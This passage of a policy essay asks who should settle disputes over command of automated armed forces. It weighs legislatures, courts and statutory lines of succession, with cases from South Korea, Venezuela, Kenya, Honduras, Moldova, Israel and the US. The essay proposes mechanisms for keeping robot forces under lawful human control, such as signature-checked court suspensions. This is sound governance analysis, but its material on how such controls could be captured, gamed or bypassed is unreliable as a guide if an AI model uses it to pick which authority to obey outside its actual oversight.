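Anyone trying to seize or keep command may also try to prevent a quorum, as Yoon did with his cordon in Seoul. Emergency rules can help by letting any of several people call a session and letting members vote remotely with personal keys, but only if the legislature adopts the rules before a crisis. When Peru's Congress hurried Castillo's removal, his lawyers argued that it had skipped steps in its own procedure. A losing president can always raise that kind of objection if the rules for acting quickly are unclear. Remote voting also makes members easier to coerce in secret, because an armed visitor can force a member to vote at home without witnesses.

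A president who can't prevent a vote may set up a second legislature. On 5 January 2020, Venezuelan security forces kept Guaidó out of the parliament building while a dissident, Luis Parra, took the Speaker's chair with the support of Maduro's party. Parra claimed 81 votes but produced no roll call. The opposition met at a newspaper's offices and re-elected Guaidó as Speaker with 100 votes. A machine programmed to accept the Speaker's signature would have had two people claiming that office.

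An automated force would have done better to ignore the chair and count members. A majority of the 167 seats is 84, so the number Parra claimed fell short, and Guaidó's 100 was enough wherever the members met. But counting members requires an agreed list, and whoever keeps that list can decide a close vote. The list would have had to include the alternates who stood in for members in jail or exile. The Supreme Tribunal had also suspended three opposition members from the state of Amazonas after the 2015 election.

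Partisan majorities are harder to fix, since the members themselves are the problem. Andrew Johnson had no vice-president when the Senate tried him in 1868, so next in line was Benjamin Wade, the Senate's president pro tempore, who sat as one of his judges and voted to convict. Just as the trial began, Charles Sumner tried to stop a newly elected Maryland Democrat from taking his seat. Edmund Ross, a Republican senator who voted to acquit and had a reputation to defend, writes that his party made conviction a test of loyalty. Johnson survived because conviction required a two-thirds vote. That threshold protects a president from a slim hostile majority, but it also protects a guilty president who keeps the support of more than one-third of the Senate.

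Legislatures are also slow, although they can act quickly when their members are nearby and angry. Peru's Congress voted two hours after the president's declaration, and South Korea's National Assembly voted two and a half hours after. If the dispute begins at night, or the legislature is in recess or under attack, the interim rule will decide who commands for some days.

### An order and an election, with numbers

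Suppose a legislature has a single chamber of 300 members, 160 from the opposition and 140 from the president's party. The president sends armed robots into the capital, and a court has already called the order unlawful. The law requires the robots to withdraw once 151 members sign a demand.

The president can defeat the demand by detaining ten of the opposition's 160 members, which leaves it one vote short of the required 151. Counting only the members who are free to vote would be worse, because he could detain 21, leaving 139, and his own 140 members could then approve whatever he wanted. With a fixed threshold, detentions can block a ruling but can't give him the votes to pass one.

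The better remedy is to reverse the default, so that a domestic deployment lapses after 48 hours unless 151 members confirm it. The president would then need eleven votes from the other side, and arresting members would not bring him closer to 151. If the chamber can't meet, a standing committee of 30, split 16 to 14, could extend the order for a week by 20 votes, so he would need six opponents. An opposition that stayed away could deny a lawful president troops he needed against an armed uprising, and the same weakness would make the rule a bad one for defence against invasion. The rule also leaves the president free to act in the first 48 hours, so the machines would need a standing ban on entering the chamber or detaining its members, whoever gives the order.

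Letting the legislature decide works less well when the count is disputed. Suppose the president has lost, the electoral authority has certified his challenger, and this time the president's party has the 160 seats. If a simple majority may overturn the certificate, he stays in office. American practice gives little reason to expect legislators to restrain themselves. In January 2021, after courts and state officials had rejected the claims of fraud, 139 members of the House voted to sustain at least one objection to the electoral votes. Congress has since raised the threshold for debating an objection to one-fifth of each chamber, and a majority of both must uphold it.

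If overturning the certificate required 200 of 300 votes, the president would need 40 of the challenger's 140 supporters. But if the president had captured the electoral authority and it issued a false certificate, the challenger would need 60 members of the president's party to overturn it. With a threshold that high, the electoral authority decides the count and the legislature can correct only the most blatant errors.

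The members may also have won their seats in the same election. If fraud claims cover 30 seats, and the other 270 split 138 to 132, neither side has the 151 needed for a majority until someone rules on the disputed seats. In many countries, a court makes that ruling.

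## Letting the courts decide

In August 2017 Kenya's electoral commission announced that the incumbent, Uhuru Kenyatta, had won the presidential election with 54% of the vote to Raila Odinga's 44%. Odinga petitioned the Supreme Court on 18 August, and on 1 September the court annulled the election in *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* (2017). Mutuma (2021), in *Kenya's annulled presidential election*, calls the decision the first of its kind. Kenyatta called the judges crooks but stood in the new election they had ordered.

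### The case for judges

Alexander Hamilton argued in Federalist 78 (1788) that the judiciary would be the weakest branch of government, because it controls neither the army nor the money and depends on the executive to carry out its judgments. That weakness is useful in an arbiter of command disputes, because a judge, unlike a general, has no troops he could use to settle the next dispute in his own favour. In most countries, judges also cannot become president by ruling for one side.

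Courts also give their reasons in public. South Korea's Constitutional Court answered Yoon's justifications for martial law one by one, so anyone could check whether the judges had applied the constitution or invented rules of their own. Most people are also used to treating a court's judgment as final. In December 2000 Al Gore conceded the American presidential election the day after the Supreme Court stopped the recount in Florida, although he said he strongly disagreed with the ruling.

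A judgment is also easy to authenticate. It is a dated document with a case number and the names of the judges who agreed to it. Each judge could sign with a personal cryptographic key, and a machine could check that enough of them had signed. The machine would need a list of the judges, but a list of nine people who serve for many years is much harder to dispute than a list of 300 legislators.

Courts already decide whether military orders are lawful, though usually too late to affect what happens. Under American military law, as Ghiotto explains, soldiers who disobey an order do so at their own risk, because courts presume that orders are lawful. At the court-martial, a military judge decides whether the order was lawful. One serviceman who refused an anthrax vaccination got thirty days' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. The prospect of a court-martial doesn't influence a machine,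 so in an automated force the court would have to rule on an order before the force carried it out.

### What a court needs before it can rule

Courts generally can't open a case themselves. They need jurisdiction, which is legal power over that kind of dispute, and a party with standing, which is a stake that entitles someone to sue. They also need a quorum of judges and, usually, a decision to review.

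A court may refuse to rule on a dispute until there is a decision to review. In March 2025, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to dismiss Ronen Bar, head of the Shin Bet, the internal security agency. On 18 March, three Supreme Court judges, sitting as the High Court of Justice, rejected a petition to stop him. They called it "premature" because the government had not yet decided anything (Benson 2025, *Israeli High Court Rejects Petition to Block Security Chief’s Dismissal*). The cabinet voted to dismiss Bar two days later, and a judge froze the dismissal within hours. That was fast enough for a personnel decision, but an automated force might carry out an order within seconds of receiving it, so a court that can act only after the order would need the force to wait.

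The government also argued that only Bar had standing, not the civic groups that had brought the case. Cohen and Shany (2025), in *Israel’s Shin Bet Saga, Continued*, explain that the court's president, Isaac Amit, rejected this because the public interest was so strong. American courts are stricter about standing. In 2016 Nathan Smith, an army captain who sincerely wanted to know whether his orders were valid, asked a federal court whether the campaign against the Islamic State was lawful without fresh authorisation from Congress. The judge held that he had no standing, so the court did not answer his question.

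Kenya's Supreme Court needs five of its seven judges to hear a case. On 25 October 2017, the day before the repeat presidential election, it was due to hear a request to postpone the vote, but only two judges came, and the election went ahead without a ruling. The evening before the hearing, gunmen had shot and wounded a police officer assigned to the deputy chief justice. It's unclear whether the attack was related to the case.

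### The political question doctrine

American courts may decline a dispute even when they have jurisdiction, a party with standing and a quorum. Under the political question doctrine, they won't decide matters that they think the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president.

The doctrine's founding case grew out of a command dispute. In 1842 Rhode Island had two governments, one under a royal charter of 1663 that gave the vote mainly to landowners, and another, led by Thomas Dorr, under a new constitution that reformers had put to a popular vote without official permission. Dorr's supporters tried to seize the arsenal in Providence, and the charter government declared martial law. Militiamen under Luther Borden broke into the house of Martin Luther, who supported Dorr, and Luther sued for trespass. Borden replied that he had followed lawful orders, so a court would have to decide which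 government had been entitled to give them.

In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), Chief Justice Taney refused to decide whether Rhode Island's charter government or its rival was lawful. He pointed out that if the charter government had been unlawful, its taxes, salaries and court judgments would be void too. He held that Congress decides which state government is legitimate when it seats that state's members. A 1795 law also let the president call out the militia to help a state suppress an insurrection, which required him to choose which governor to help. President John Tyler had recognised the charter governor.

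Taney's refusal therefore left the choice with Tyler and Congress. That was tolerable in Rhode Island, because Tyler wasn't one of the claimants. If two people claimed the presidency itself and the courts refused to decide for the same reason, whichever claimant already ran the executive branch might make the decision.

Since *Baker v. Carr* (1962), courts have used a list of six signs that a question is political. The two most important are that the Constitution's text gives the question to another branch and that no workable legal standard exists for answering it. Another is an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made, which a president's lawyers would surely cite during a military operation. But in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court relied only on the two main signs, which suggests that the others now count for less.

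The doctrine keeps courts out of some command disputes but not others. American courts do hear disputes over election counts, as in 2000, but they almost certainly would not review an impeachment. In *Nixon v. United States* (1993), a case about a federal judge called Walter Nixon, the Supreme Court held that the Senate alone decides how to try impeachments. The Court gave up the power to review them in order to protect finality, warning that if courts could review a president's removal, nobody could be sure of the successor's legitimacy while the case went on.

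American courts have left room to review some disputed military orders. In *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), after National Guardsmen shot students at Kent State University, the Supreme Court refused to let judges supervise the Guard's training and standing orders, but it left room for lawsuits over particular unlawful acts. In June 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the Trump administration's claim that no court could review the president's decision to take control of California's National Guard, though it deferred heavily to his judgment of the facts.

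A force built to wait for a court's ruling needs an instruction for what to do if the court declines to give one. Congress could make a refusal less likely by writing statutes with clear conditions that a judge can easily apply, for example that armed robots may enter a city only at the governor's request. But it couldn't force the courts to decide a question that the Constitution gives to someone else.

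### Four courts in a crisis

| | Kenya, 2017 | Honduras, 2009 | Moldova, 2019 | Israel, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Was the presidential election valid? | Could the president hold a referendum and dismiss the military chief? | Had parliament missed its deadline to form a government? | Could the cabinet dismiss the Shin Bet's head? |
| Time to judgment | 14 days | One day to reinstate the military chief | Rulings on three successive days | Hours for a freeze, 62 days for a judgment |
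| Obedience | The electoral commission held a new election | The president refused; the army arrested him and flew him abroad | One government obeyed, the other did not | Bar stayed in post while ministers protested |
| Aftermath | The loser boycotted the new vote and the incumbent won | Seven months under a government that no country recognised | The court withdrew its rulings | Bar resigned; the cabinet openly rejected an order in 2026 |

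Kenya's constitution gives the Supreme Court 14 days to decide a petition against a presidential election. In 2017 the court met the deadline by announcing its decision, reached by four votes to two, and giving its reasons later, on 20 September, as the Supreme Court of Kenya recalled in a later case. Under a similar procedure, automated forces could act on a ruling before the court published its reasons.

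During those weeks Kenyatta remained commander-in-chief. The constitution stops a president from appointing ministers or judges between the first vote and the next inauguration, but it lets him keep command. Odinga boycotted the new election, Kenyatta won with about 98% of the vote, and the court upheld that result. This settled the legal question, but the political dispute continued. In January 2018 Odinga took an oath as "people's president" before a crowd, and the two men made peace in March. The ruling that annulled the first vote was also much easier for Kenyatta to obey than an order to hand power to Odinga would have been, since it required only two more months and a second campaign.

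In Honduras, President Manuel Zelaya wanted a non-binding referendum on whether to call an assembly to rewrite the constitution, but the courts declared the referendum unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Honduran Political Crisis, June 2009-January 2010*, on 24 June 2009 Zelaya ordered the head of the armed forces, Romeo Vásquez, to resign for refusing to help with the vote. Thirty-six other commanders resigned, and the next day the Supreme Court ordered Zelaya to reinstate Vásquez. On 28 June soldiers seized Zelaya at his residence and flew him to Costa Rica.

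Military leaders said they were following a court order to remove President Manuel Zelaya, according to JURIST's *Honduras president removed from country in military coup after court order* (2009). The court then produced an arrest warrant dated 26 June, which it said it had issued in secret. But an arrest warrant orders the police or army to bring someone before a judge, and the Honduran constitution forbids expelling citizens. The soldiers arrested Zelaya but then expelled him, which made a trial impossible. A judge later dismissed the charges against the commanders, saying they had acted to avoid bloodshed.

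ASIL's *Honduras* notes that all 15 justices defended Zelaya's removal. Congress accepted a resignation letter that Zelaya called a forgery and installed its own president, Roberto Micheletti, in his place. Hondurans still disagreed about who was president, with 42% recognising Zelaya and 36% Micheletti in a poll that October. The officers may have believed they were obeying the court, but the warrant was secret, so nobody outside could check this on the day.

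Moldova's Constitutional Court ruled quickly and unanimously in 2019. Parliament had three months to form a government. IPN's *Venice Commission* reports that on the usual calendar count the deadline was 9 June. The court instead counted 90 days, which made it 7 June. On 8 June a new coalition elected Maia Sandu prime minister, and the court declared this unconstitutional. On 9 June it suspended the president, Igor Dodon, for refusing to dissolve parliament. The sitting prime minister, Pavel Filip, took over Dodon's powers and called an election.

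Moldova now had two governments. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, found that the court had broken its own procedures and treated the parties unequally (Council of Europe, *Moldova*, 2019). Filip gave up power on 14 June under pressure from abroad, and the next day the court reversed its rulings. CRJM (2019), a Moldovan legal group, wrote that this reversal had "totally undermined" the court's role as guarantor of the constitution. The court's president resigned on 20 June, and the other judges soon followed.

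The Moldovan judges seem to have followed the balance of power rather than settled it. Outsiders could not tell from the judges' unanimity whether they were independent. If the police and army had been automated and had obeyed the court's rulings, Filip would have controlled every armed unit that weekend and had much less reason to give up.

### Whom Israeli officials said they would obey

The cabinet voted to dismiss Bar while his agency was investigating some of Netanyahu's advisers over alleged payments from Qatar. Yosef, Izso and colleagues report in *Israeli Supreme Court freezes Netanyahu government's dismissal of head of internal security* that, after the freeze, a minister told the court its order was void. On 8 April the court extended the freeze. Ynet's *High Court blocks firing of Shin Bet chief* reports that it also prohibited the government from giving directives to Bar's subordinates.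 Otherwise, ministers could have got around the freeze by leaving Bar in office and running the agency through his deputies.

Officials then had to take sides publicly. The police commissioner, Daniel Levi, told reporters that he would follow the court's rulings, while his minister tried to interrupt him (The Jerusalem Post, 2025). Bar wrote in an affidavit that he had been expected to obey the prime minister over the court in a constitutional crisis, according to The Irish Times' *Affidavit from Shin Bet chief alleges Binyamin Netanyahu requested illegal actions* (2025). Netanyahu replied that the transcript Bar had attached contained no such demand. Eichner and Bandel, in *Netanyahu does not explicitly deny telling Bar to obey him*, point out that this wasn't quite a denial.

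Bar announced his resignation on 28 April. The government cancelled the dismissal the next day and asked the court to drop the case, but the court ruled anyway on 21 May. According to Cohen and Shany, it found that the government had skipped the required vetting committee, Netanyahu had a conflict of interest, and Bar had not had a fair hearing. Since Bar was already leaving, the court had nothing to order. The day after the ruling, Netanyahu announced David Zini as the next head of the Shin Bet, against the attorney general's instructions, and Zini took over that October.

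Defiance became more open in 2026, in a dispute over the council that regulates commercial broadcasting. In June the court froze the government's appointments and kept the old council in place. Several old members had resigned, leaving too few for a quorum. Ynet's *How a High Court order on TV regulation escalated* reports that the judges strongly suspected them of trying to frustrate the court. The judges told the council to ignore the vacancies when counting its quorum. On 5 July the cabinet resolved unanimously not to recognise anything the council did.

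In the dispute over Israel's TV regulator, the government had a serious argument, since the statute required a quorum and the court had set that requirement aside. The court warned officials that they could be personally liable for damages if they broke the law. According to The Media Line's *Israel's Cabinet Moves To Defy High Court in TV Regulator Fight*, a police spokesman was asked whether officers would obey the court or their minister if the two conflicted, and he said the police would obey "whoever Israeli law requires it to obey." This didn't settle whom they would obey, because both sides claimed the law supported them. Telling an AI system to respect the chain of command would leave the same question open.

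### When governments obey

Courts have no armies, so political scientists have studied why governments obey them. In *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005), Georg Vanberg argues that a government obeys an unwelcome ruling if voters would notice defiance and punish it. If evasion would be hard to see or the public wouldn't care, the government can evade the ruling, and judges are more cautious when they expect this. Jeffrey Staton's work on Mexico (2010) shows that the Supreme Court tried to make defiance visible by giving more publicity to rulings that struck down government policies.

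Both conditions seem to matter. When the Israeli cabinet defied the court over Bar, it faced immediate consequences. Technology companies threatened to shut down, according to Jewish News' *Israeli tech leaders threaten shutdown over Shin Bet chief dismissal*, and Bar kept his post. Amir Ohana, the speaker of the Israeli parliament, defied the court very publicly in 2026 but faced far milder consequences. In July, the court ordered him to repeat a flawed vote for state comptroller "as quickly as possible". He refused, and in August he said he was proud of refusing. Sharon's *Court blasts Knesset Speaker Ohana for blocking comptroller vote but doesn’t intervene* reports that by November an election had passed and the court thought it was too late to order anything. It condemned Ohana and awarded costs of 10,000 shekels, about $3,160.

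Judges may also side with whoever they expect to win. Gretchen Helmke found that Argentine judges, who often lost their posts when governments changed, ruled against a government more often once it looked likely to lose power. Such judges would be poor arbiters of a disputed vote count, because their ruling would tend to help the candidate they already expected to win.

### Slow, and unelected

The most common objection to courts is that they are slow, but a single judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within hours. South Korea's Constitutional Court took 111 days to remove President Yoon. Israel's Supreme Court took 62 days to rule on the dismissal of Shin Bet chief Ronen Bar, but one of its judges froze the dismissal within hours. A country could keep a small emergency panel on call at all times, with judges in different cities who can meet by video, and let its rulings stand only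 until the full court meets.

A small panel is easier to capture than the full court. Suppose a president has captured three of nine judges, too few to win a vote of the full court. If a lottery picks a panel of three that decides by majority, captured judges will hold the majority on 19 of the 84 possible panels, or 23%. Requiring a unanimous panel to suspend a president's order would make things worse, because one captured judge could then block the suspension, and 64 of the 84 panels (76%) include at least one. With a panel of five that decides by majority, the chance of a captured majority falls to 12%. The draw should take place after someone files the case, so that the president can't plan around the result in advance.

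The other objection is that nobody elected the judges. Kelsen answered that judges who annul an act are applying a higher law that elected bodies made. His answer works better for a rule about who won an election than for a vague emergency clause, which leaves judges more to decide. A legislature can reduce the problem by writing narrower rules.

### If judgments enforced themselves

Courts can't enforce their own judgments, and in *Merryman* a garrison kept the marshal out. If an automated force's systems checked for the court's signature and stopped obeying any order the court suspended, judges would no longer need a cooperative president, or voters who would punish a defiant one. This would probably be the largest increase in judicial power since courts began to strike down statutes.

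Hamilton thought judges were safe because they couldn't act alone. That reason for trusting them would be much weaker if automated forces obeyed court rulings directly. Judges would also have one less reason for caution, since they would no longer have to consider whether anyone would carry out a doubtful ruling. A president would have much more to gain from appointing allies as judges.

The best safeguard is to limit what a ruling can do. The systems could let a court suspend an order or confirm which claimant holds the office, but never let it start an operation. Automated forces then couldn't have carried out the Honduran warrant, and the police would have had to arrest Zelaya. The limit would also block some useful rulings. In the comptroller case, for instance, automation wouldn't have helped because the court needed Ohana to do something. But a wrongly suspended deployment is usually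 easier to repair than a wrongful arrest of a president. Suspensions should cover domestic operations only, because an attacker would target a court that could halt the country's defence.

Limiting courts to suspending orders would not have solved Moldova's problem, because the harmful rulings there decided who governed. Rulings that confirm a claimant therefore need stronger safeguards than rulings that suspend an order. The systems could require a majority of the full court and a published ruling. They could also leave the previous commander with only defensive powers until a short period for objections had passed. Requiring a second body, such as the electoral authority, to confirm the same claimant would also help.

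### A disputed order, hour by hour

Suppose that at 08:00 on a Monday the president orders armed robots into the capital, saying that protesters threaten the ministries. The city sues at 11:00. At 17:00 a judge rules the order unlawful and orders the robots to leave. The government appeals at 20:00, and at 23:00 an appeal judge suspends the ruling until a panel can hear both sides on Wednesday at 09:00. The panel lets the robots stay for now. The following Monday it reverses the first judge and holds that the president's order was lawful from the start.

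If the robots obeyed the latest ruling at once, they would leave at 17:00 and return at 23:00. Both movements are risky, and for six hours the ministries would lack protection they were legally entitled to. If the robots waited for the final judgment, they would stay throughout. That is the correct outcome in this case, but the same rule would let a president who had given an unlawful order keep his robots on the streets for a week.

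A middle course is for the first ruling to freeze the robots where they stand, so that they can neither make arrests nor advance. After 48 hours the freeze becomes a withdrawal, unless a panel has heard both sides and lifted it. In this example the freeze lasts from 17:00 on Monday to 09:00 on Wednesday, so the first judge's mistake deprives a lawful president of the robots for 40 hours, and human police have to take over their work. If the government had stalled to prevent a hearing, the robots would have withdrawn at 17:00 on Wednesday.

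People already have a legal duty to obey court rulings that may turn out to be wrong. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the US Supreme Court upheld the punishment of civil rights marchers, including Martin Luther King Jr., who had defied a judge's ban on their march. The Court did not decide whether the ban was constitutional, because it held that the marchers should have challenged it in court before marching. If the same principle applies to a president, an order that a court suspends stays suspended until a higher court restores it.

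Nine hours would still pass before the first ruling. Peru's and South Korea's legislatures each voted within three hours of the attempt to stop them, so nine would be enough time to detain most of a parliament. The ban on detaining legislators would therefore have to cover detaining judges and seizing ballots too. If the city can file in any court, it will choose a sympathetic one, and the president's allies could get a contradictory ruling from another. Kenya avoids this by sending presidential election petitions straight to the Supreme Court, but then no higher court can correct its mistakes. For orders, using one designated court that assigns its judges by lot would keep an appeal available.

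The 2025 dispute over California's National Guard shows why it matters when a ruling takes effect. On 12 June a district judge ordered President Trump to return control of the Guard to the governor by noon the next day. The appeals court suspended the order that evening, before the deadline, so command never changed hands. A week later the court left Trump in control while the case continued. If the Guard had been an automated force that carried out the first ruling immediately, command would have passed from the president to the governor and back within a few hours.

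## Fixing the line of succession by statute

A legislature can avoid waiting for a judge by deciding in advance who takes command when the commander is gone. Most constitutions do this with an ordered list of offices. When President Hage Geingob of Namibia died in February 2024, his vice-president, Nangolo Mbumba, took the oath the same day. According to Good Authority, a site run by political scientists, constitutional successions have become more common in Africa since 1990, while coups and military appointments after a president's death have become rarer.

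A statutory list of successors applies immediately, at any hour, without anyone filing a case or assembling a quorum. Because its drafters choose offices rather than people, usually years before anyone knows who will hold them, they cannot easily favour a particular claimant.

A statutory line of succession is the easiest arbiter to encode in software. An automated force would need a table of offices in order, a credential for each current holder, and a signal showing which offices are vacant. It could then switch commanders in seconds, and if every supplier used the same table, the whole force would switch to the same person.

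### The 1947 act

The US Constitution puts the vice-president next in line after the president and lets Congress choose the "Officer" who acts as president if neither can serve. Congress passed laws doing so in 1792, 1886 and 1947. The current law, *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024) in the U.S. Code, applies when death, resignation, removal, inability or failure to qualify leaves nobody in either office.

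The Speaker of the House is next in line after the vice-president, and must resign as Speaker and as a member of the House before acting as president. If there is no Speaker, or the Speaker doesn't qualify, the president pro tempore of the Senate, by custom the longest-serving senator of the majority party, takes over on the same terms. The line then runs through the Cabinet, from the secretary of state to the secretary of homeland security. It has 18 posts, including the vice-president.

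Everyone on the list must meet the Constitution's requirements for a president: being at least 35, a natural-born citizen and a resident for 14 years (Congressional Research Service, 2007). For Cabinet officers, the code also requires that the Senate confirmed them before the president pro tempore dropped out of the line, and that the House has not impeached them. The timing rule stops anyone from appointing an ally to an empty Cabinet post once succession has reached the Cabinet.

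A Cabinet officer who becomes acting president can still lose the job. Suppose an attack kills the president, the vice-president, the Speaker and the president pro tempore, and the secretary of state is in a coma. The treasury secretary takes the oath, which counts as resigning from the Treasury. If the secretary of state wakes up, the acting president stays in office, because the act protects him from other Cabinet officers. But if the House elects a new Speaker two weeks later, she can resign her seat and displace him, which lawyers call bumping, and he is left with neither job.

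The Contrarian's *Our Perilous Succession Process* points out that a Speaker could benefit from this power without using it, by threatening to take the office from an acting president who didn't do as she wished. An automated force that followed the act would also have to change commanders whenever the Speaker chose, perhaps in the middle of a war.

### Do legislators belong on the list?

Amar and Amar (1995), in *Is the Presidential Succession Law Constitutional?*, argue that the Speaker and the president pro tempore shouldn't be in the line because members of Congress are not "Officers" in the sense the succession clause intends. James Madison made the same objection to the 1792 act. In FindLaw's *Constitutional Accidents Waiting to Happen Again*, the Amars add that a Cabinet line keeps the government closer to what people voted for, since a country that elected a Republican ticket shouldn't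 end up with a Democratic president because the president and vice president died. Akhil Amar argued in his testimony to Congress, *Presidential Succession Act*, that a line made up only of executive officers would also remove Congress's conflict of interest and prevent congressional leaders from displacing a Cabinet officer who is already acting as president.

The main reply is historical. The Reform Club's *My Next Paper* (2016) points out that majorities in both houses of the Second Congress voted to put legislators in the line, and many of those members knew the Constitution's drafters or had been among them. Goldstein (2022) finds the choice of 1792 quite logical, because the Constitutional Convention had made the president of the Senate next in line before it invented the vice-presidency, and the Senate was meant to be an elite body that advised the president. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy,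 a law professors' blog, notes that Madison lost this argument at the time. Its author once agreed with the Amars but later changed his mind.

The 1792 vote is decent evidence of what "Officer" meant, but Congress was not neutral, because many of its Federalists wanted to keep Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, from being next in line.

President Harry Truman gave the best argument for putting legislators in the line of succession. After Franklin Roosevelt's death in 1945, Truman had no vice-president, and the 1886 act put the Cabinet next in line, starting with the secretary of state. He was therefore choosing his own successor when he chose a secretary of state. Truman didn't think a president in a democracy should have that power, and wanted an elected official to be next in line.

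The disagreement matters here because it could leave more than one person claiming command. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Do Professors Akhil and Vikram Amar Still Think the Presidential Succession Act is Unconstitutional?* asked whether Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker, or Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, was next in line after Vice President Mike Pence during President Trump's first term. Another post on the blog warned that if the Amars are right, several people could claim the presidency at once. Each would have a respectable legal argument, and a court would probably not rule on it until the vacancy had happened. Whoever encoded the list for an automated force would therefore have to take a side.

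A Cabinet-only line avoids this, since both camps accept that Cabinet secretaries are officers. The Continuity of Government Commission, which the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, reached a similar conclusion for practical reasons. The commission's *The Continuity of the Presidency* (2009) found the current line inadequate for an attack that killed or disabled several people in it. Nearly everyone in the line works in Washington. According to The Contrarian, the commission wanted to remove congressional leaders and add some new officers living outside Washington, whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm.

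A successor commission proposed a line limited to the Cabinet, according to the key points that Election Law Blog reproduces. Congress has adopted neither plan, and the Speaker was still first in line in April 2026.

### When a known successor deters a plot

A fixed line also affects whether anyone tries to create a vacancy. Let *p* be the chance that a plot succeeds, *S* what it is worth to the plotter to have the successor in command, *I* what it is worth to have the incumbent there, and *c* the cost of trying, including the risk of prison or death. The plotter's expected gain is

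*p* × (*S* − *I*) − *c*

Suppose a plotter values the incumbent commander at 0 and their ideal commander at 100. The plot has a 30% chance of success, and attempting it reduces the plotter's payoff by 10.

If the successor is the incumbent's close ally, the plotter might value him only 5 points above the incumbent. The gain is then 0.3 × 5 − 10 = −8.5, so the plot isn't worth attempting. If the successor is a rival whom the plotter values 80 points above the incumbent, the gain is 0.3 × 80 − 10 = 14. The plot is worth attempting whenever this difference in value is more than *c*/*p*, or about 33 points.

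If there is no list, and the plotter thinks the ally and the rival are equally likely to take over, the successor is worth 42.5 on average and the gain is 2.75. Naming the ally turns this marginal plot into a bad one, while naming the rival makes it about five times as attractive. The effect of a list therefore depends on whom it names rather than on certainty itself.

Automation makes the bad case worse. The 30% estimate is based on the forces obeying the successor as soon as the incumbent is gone. Human officers might refuse to obey a rival who had plainly profited from a murder. If there were an even chance that they would refuse and keep the old government in place, *p* would fall to 15% and the gain to 2. Machines that follow the list regardless of how the vacancy arose would bring the gain back to 14. Designers could exclude a successor who is under suspicion, but someone would then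 have to decide who is under suspicion, so the list would no longer work without a judge.

A plot to install the next in line need not be violent, since a conviction in the Senate also creates a vacancy. The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, reports that some historians think Andrew Johnson was acquitted partly because Benjamin Wade's succession would have changed the party in power. Brownell (2021), in *Embrace of Legislative Succession*, recalls speculation in 2019 that Congress might remove both Trump and Pence, which would have made Pelosi acting president. LegBranch's *Congress Fix the Succession Act* notes that a Speaker can help create the vacancy she would fill, by impeachment or by a finding that the president is unable to serve. It adds that the prospect of a change of party lets a guilty president dismiss his impeachment as a coup.

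Putting the incumbent's allies next in line also has a drawback, because the formula applies equally to people with good reasons to remove him. If a president has begun a self-coup and everyone in line to succeed him took part, a legislator gains little by removing him alone. This is a reason to be wary of letting a president appoint his own successor without anyone's consent. Cameroon moved in that direction in 2026. ConstitutionNet's *Cameroon's 2026 Constitutional Amendment* explains that an interim leader used to take over for 20 to 120 days and organise an election, and that under the amendment a vice-president appointed by the president takes over directly. African Law Matters' *Cameroon's New Vice Presidency* objects that the country could get a president who has never stood for election. Under the formula, the change probably makes the president safer and gives his opponents less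 to gain from his death, but also less to gain from removing him lawfully.

### The crown-prince problem

An ally who is next in line may plot against the ruler, a danger the political scientist John Herz described in 1952 as the crown-prince problem. Naming an heir gives one person a strong motive to remove the ruler and take over, and the position brings followers and money that make a coup easier. The heir also has reason to hurry, because he may die first or the ruler may choose someone else.

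Leaving the succession open is dangerous in a different way. A dictator's supporters stay loyal partly because they expect rewards, and an old ruler with no heir can't promise that the rewards will continue after his death. His supporters may stage a coup early to avoid a power struggle later. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the coordination problem.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, largely prevents both disputes over the succession and attempts by the heir to seize power early. Everyone knows who comes next, and a son is young enough to wait for his father to die. A brother or a general of the ruler's own age can't expect many years in power unless he acts soon.

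Fixed terms weaken a successor's motive to remove the leader in democracies. An American vice-president who got rid of the president would gain at most the rest of a four-year term, and could get the job more safely by winning the next election. The crown-prince problem is much more serious in a country where the president never leaves office. A fixed line of succession may even increase the danger there. *Last Step to the Throne*, a game-theoretic model of rulers and their heirs, finds that a predetermined order can make conflict more likely because the ruler can't replace a successor who has grown too strong.

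### Kings and dictators

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They recorded each state's succession rule and whether domestic opponents had deposed the monarch, counting murder and death in a civil war as deposition.

| | Eldest son inherits | Election by the elite | Eldest brother inherits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
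| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap to successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

At any given point in a reign, a monarch under primogeniture had a 75% lower risk of deposition than an elected one. The risk was still 63% lower after Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. Since perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture, they also compared periods within the 12 states that changed their succession rule, and found a risk about two-thirds lower under primogeniture. In this comparison, inheritance by brothers carried a higher risk than election, so having no clear heir seems to have been safer than having one of the ruler's own age.

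Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were four to six times as likely to lose the throne by force as those whose sons did, but people who depose a king seldom crown his son, so part of that gap exists because depositions affect who succeeds. The study also counts a succession law only if at least one succession followed it and the new monarch survived his first year, which leaves out laws that failed at once.

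Kokkonen and Sundell's later paper, *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (abstract in Opalo 2020), used monarchs' natural deaths to estimate the effect of succession on civil war, because such deaths don't depend on how unpopular a king was. Across 28 states over 800 years, successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, but much less where primogeniture applied. However, primogeniture was less reliable than election or inheritance by brothers at producing adults ready to lead an army, according to Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*. A statutory list has the same drawback, since it selects whoever holds the office, even if that person is unsuited to command.

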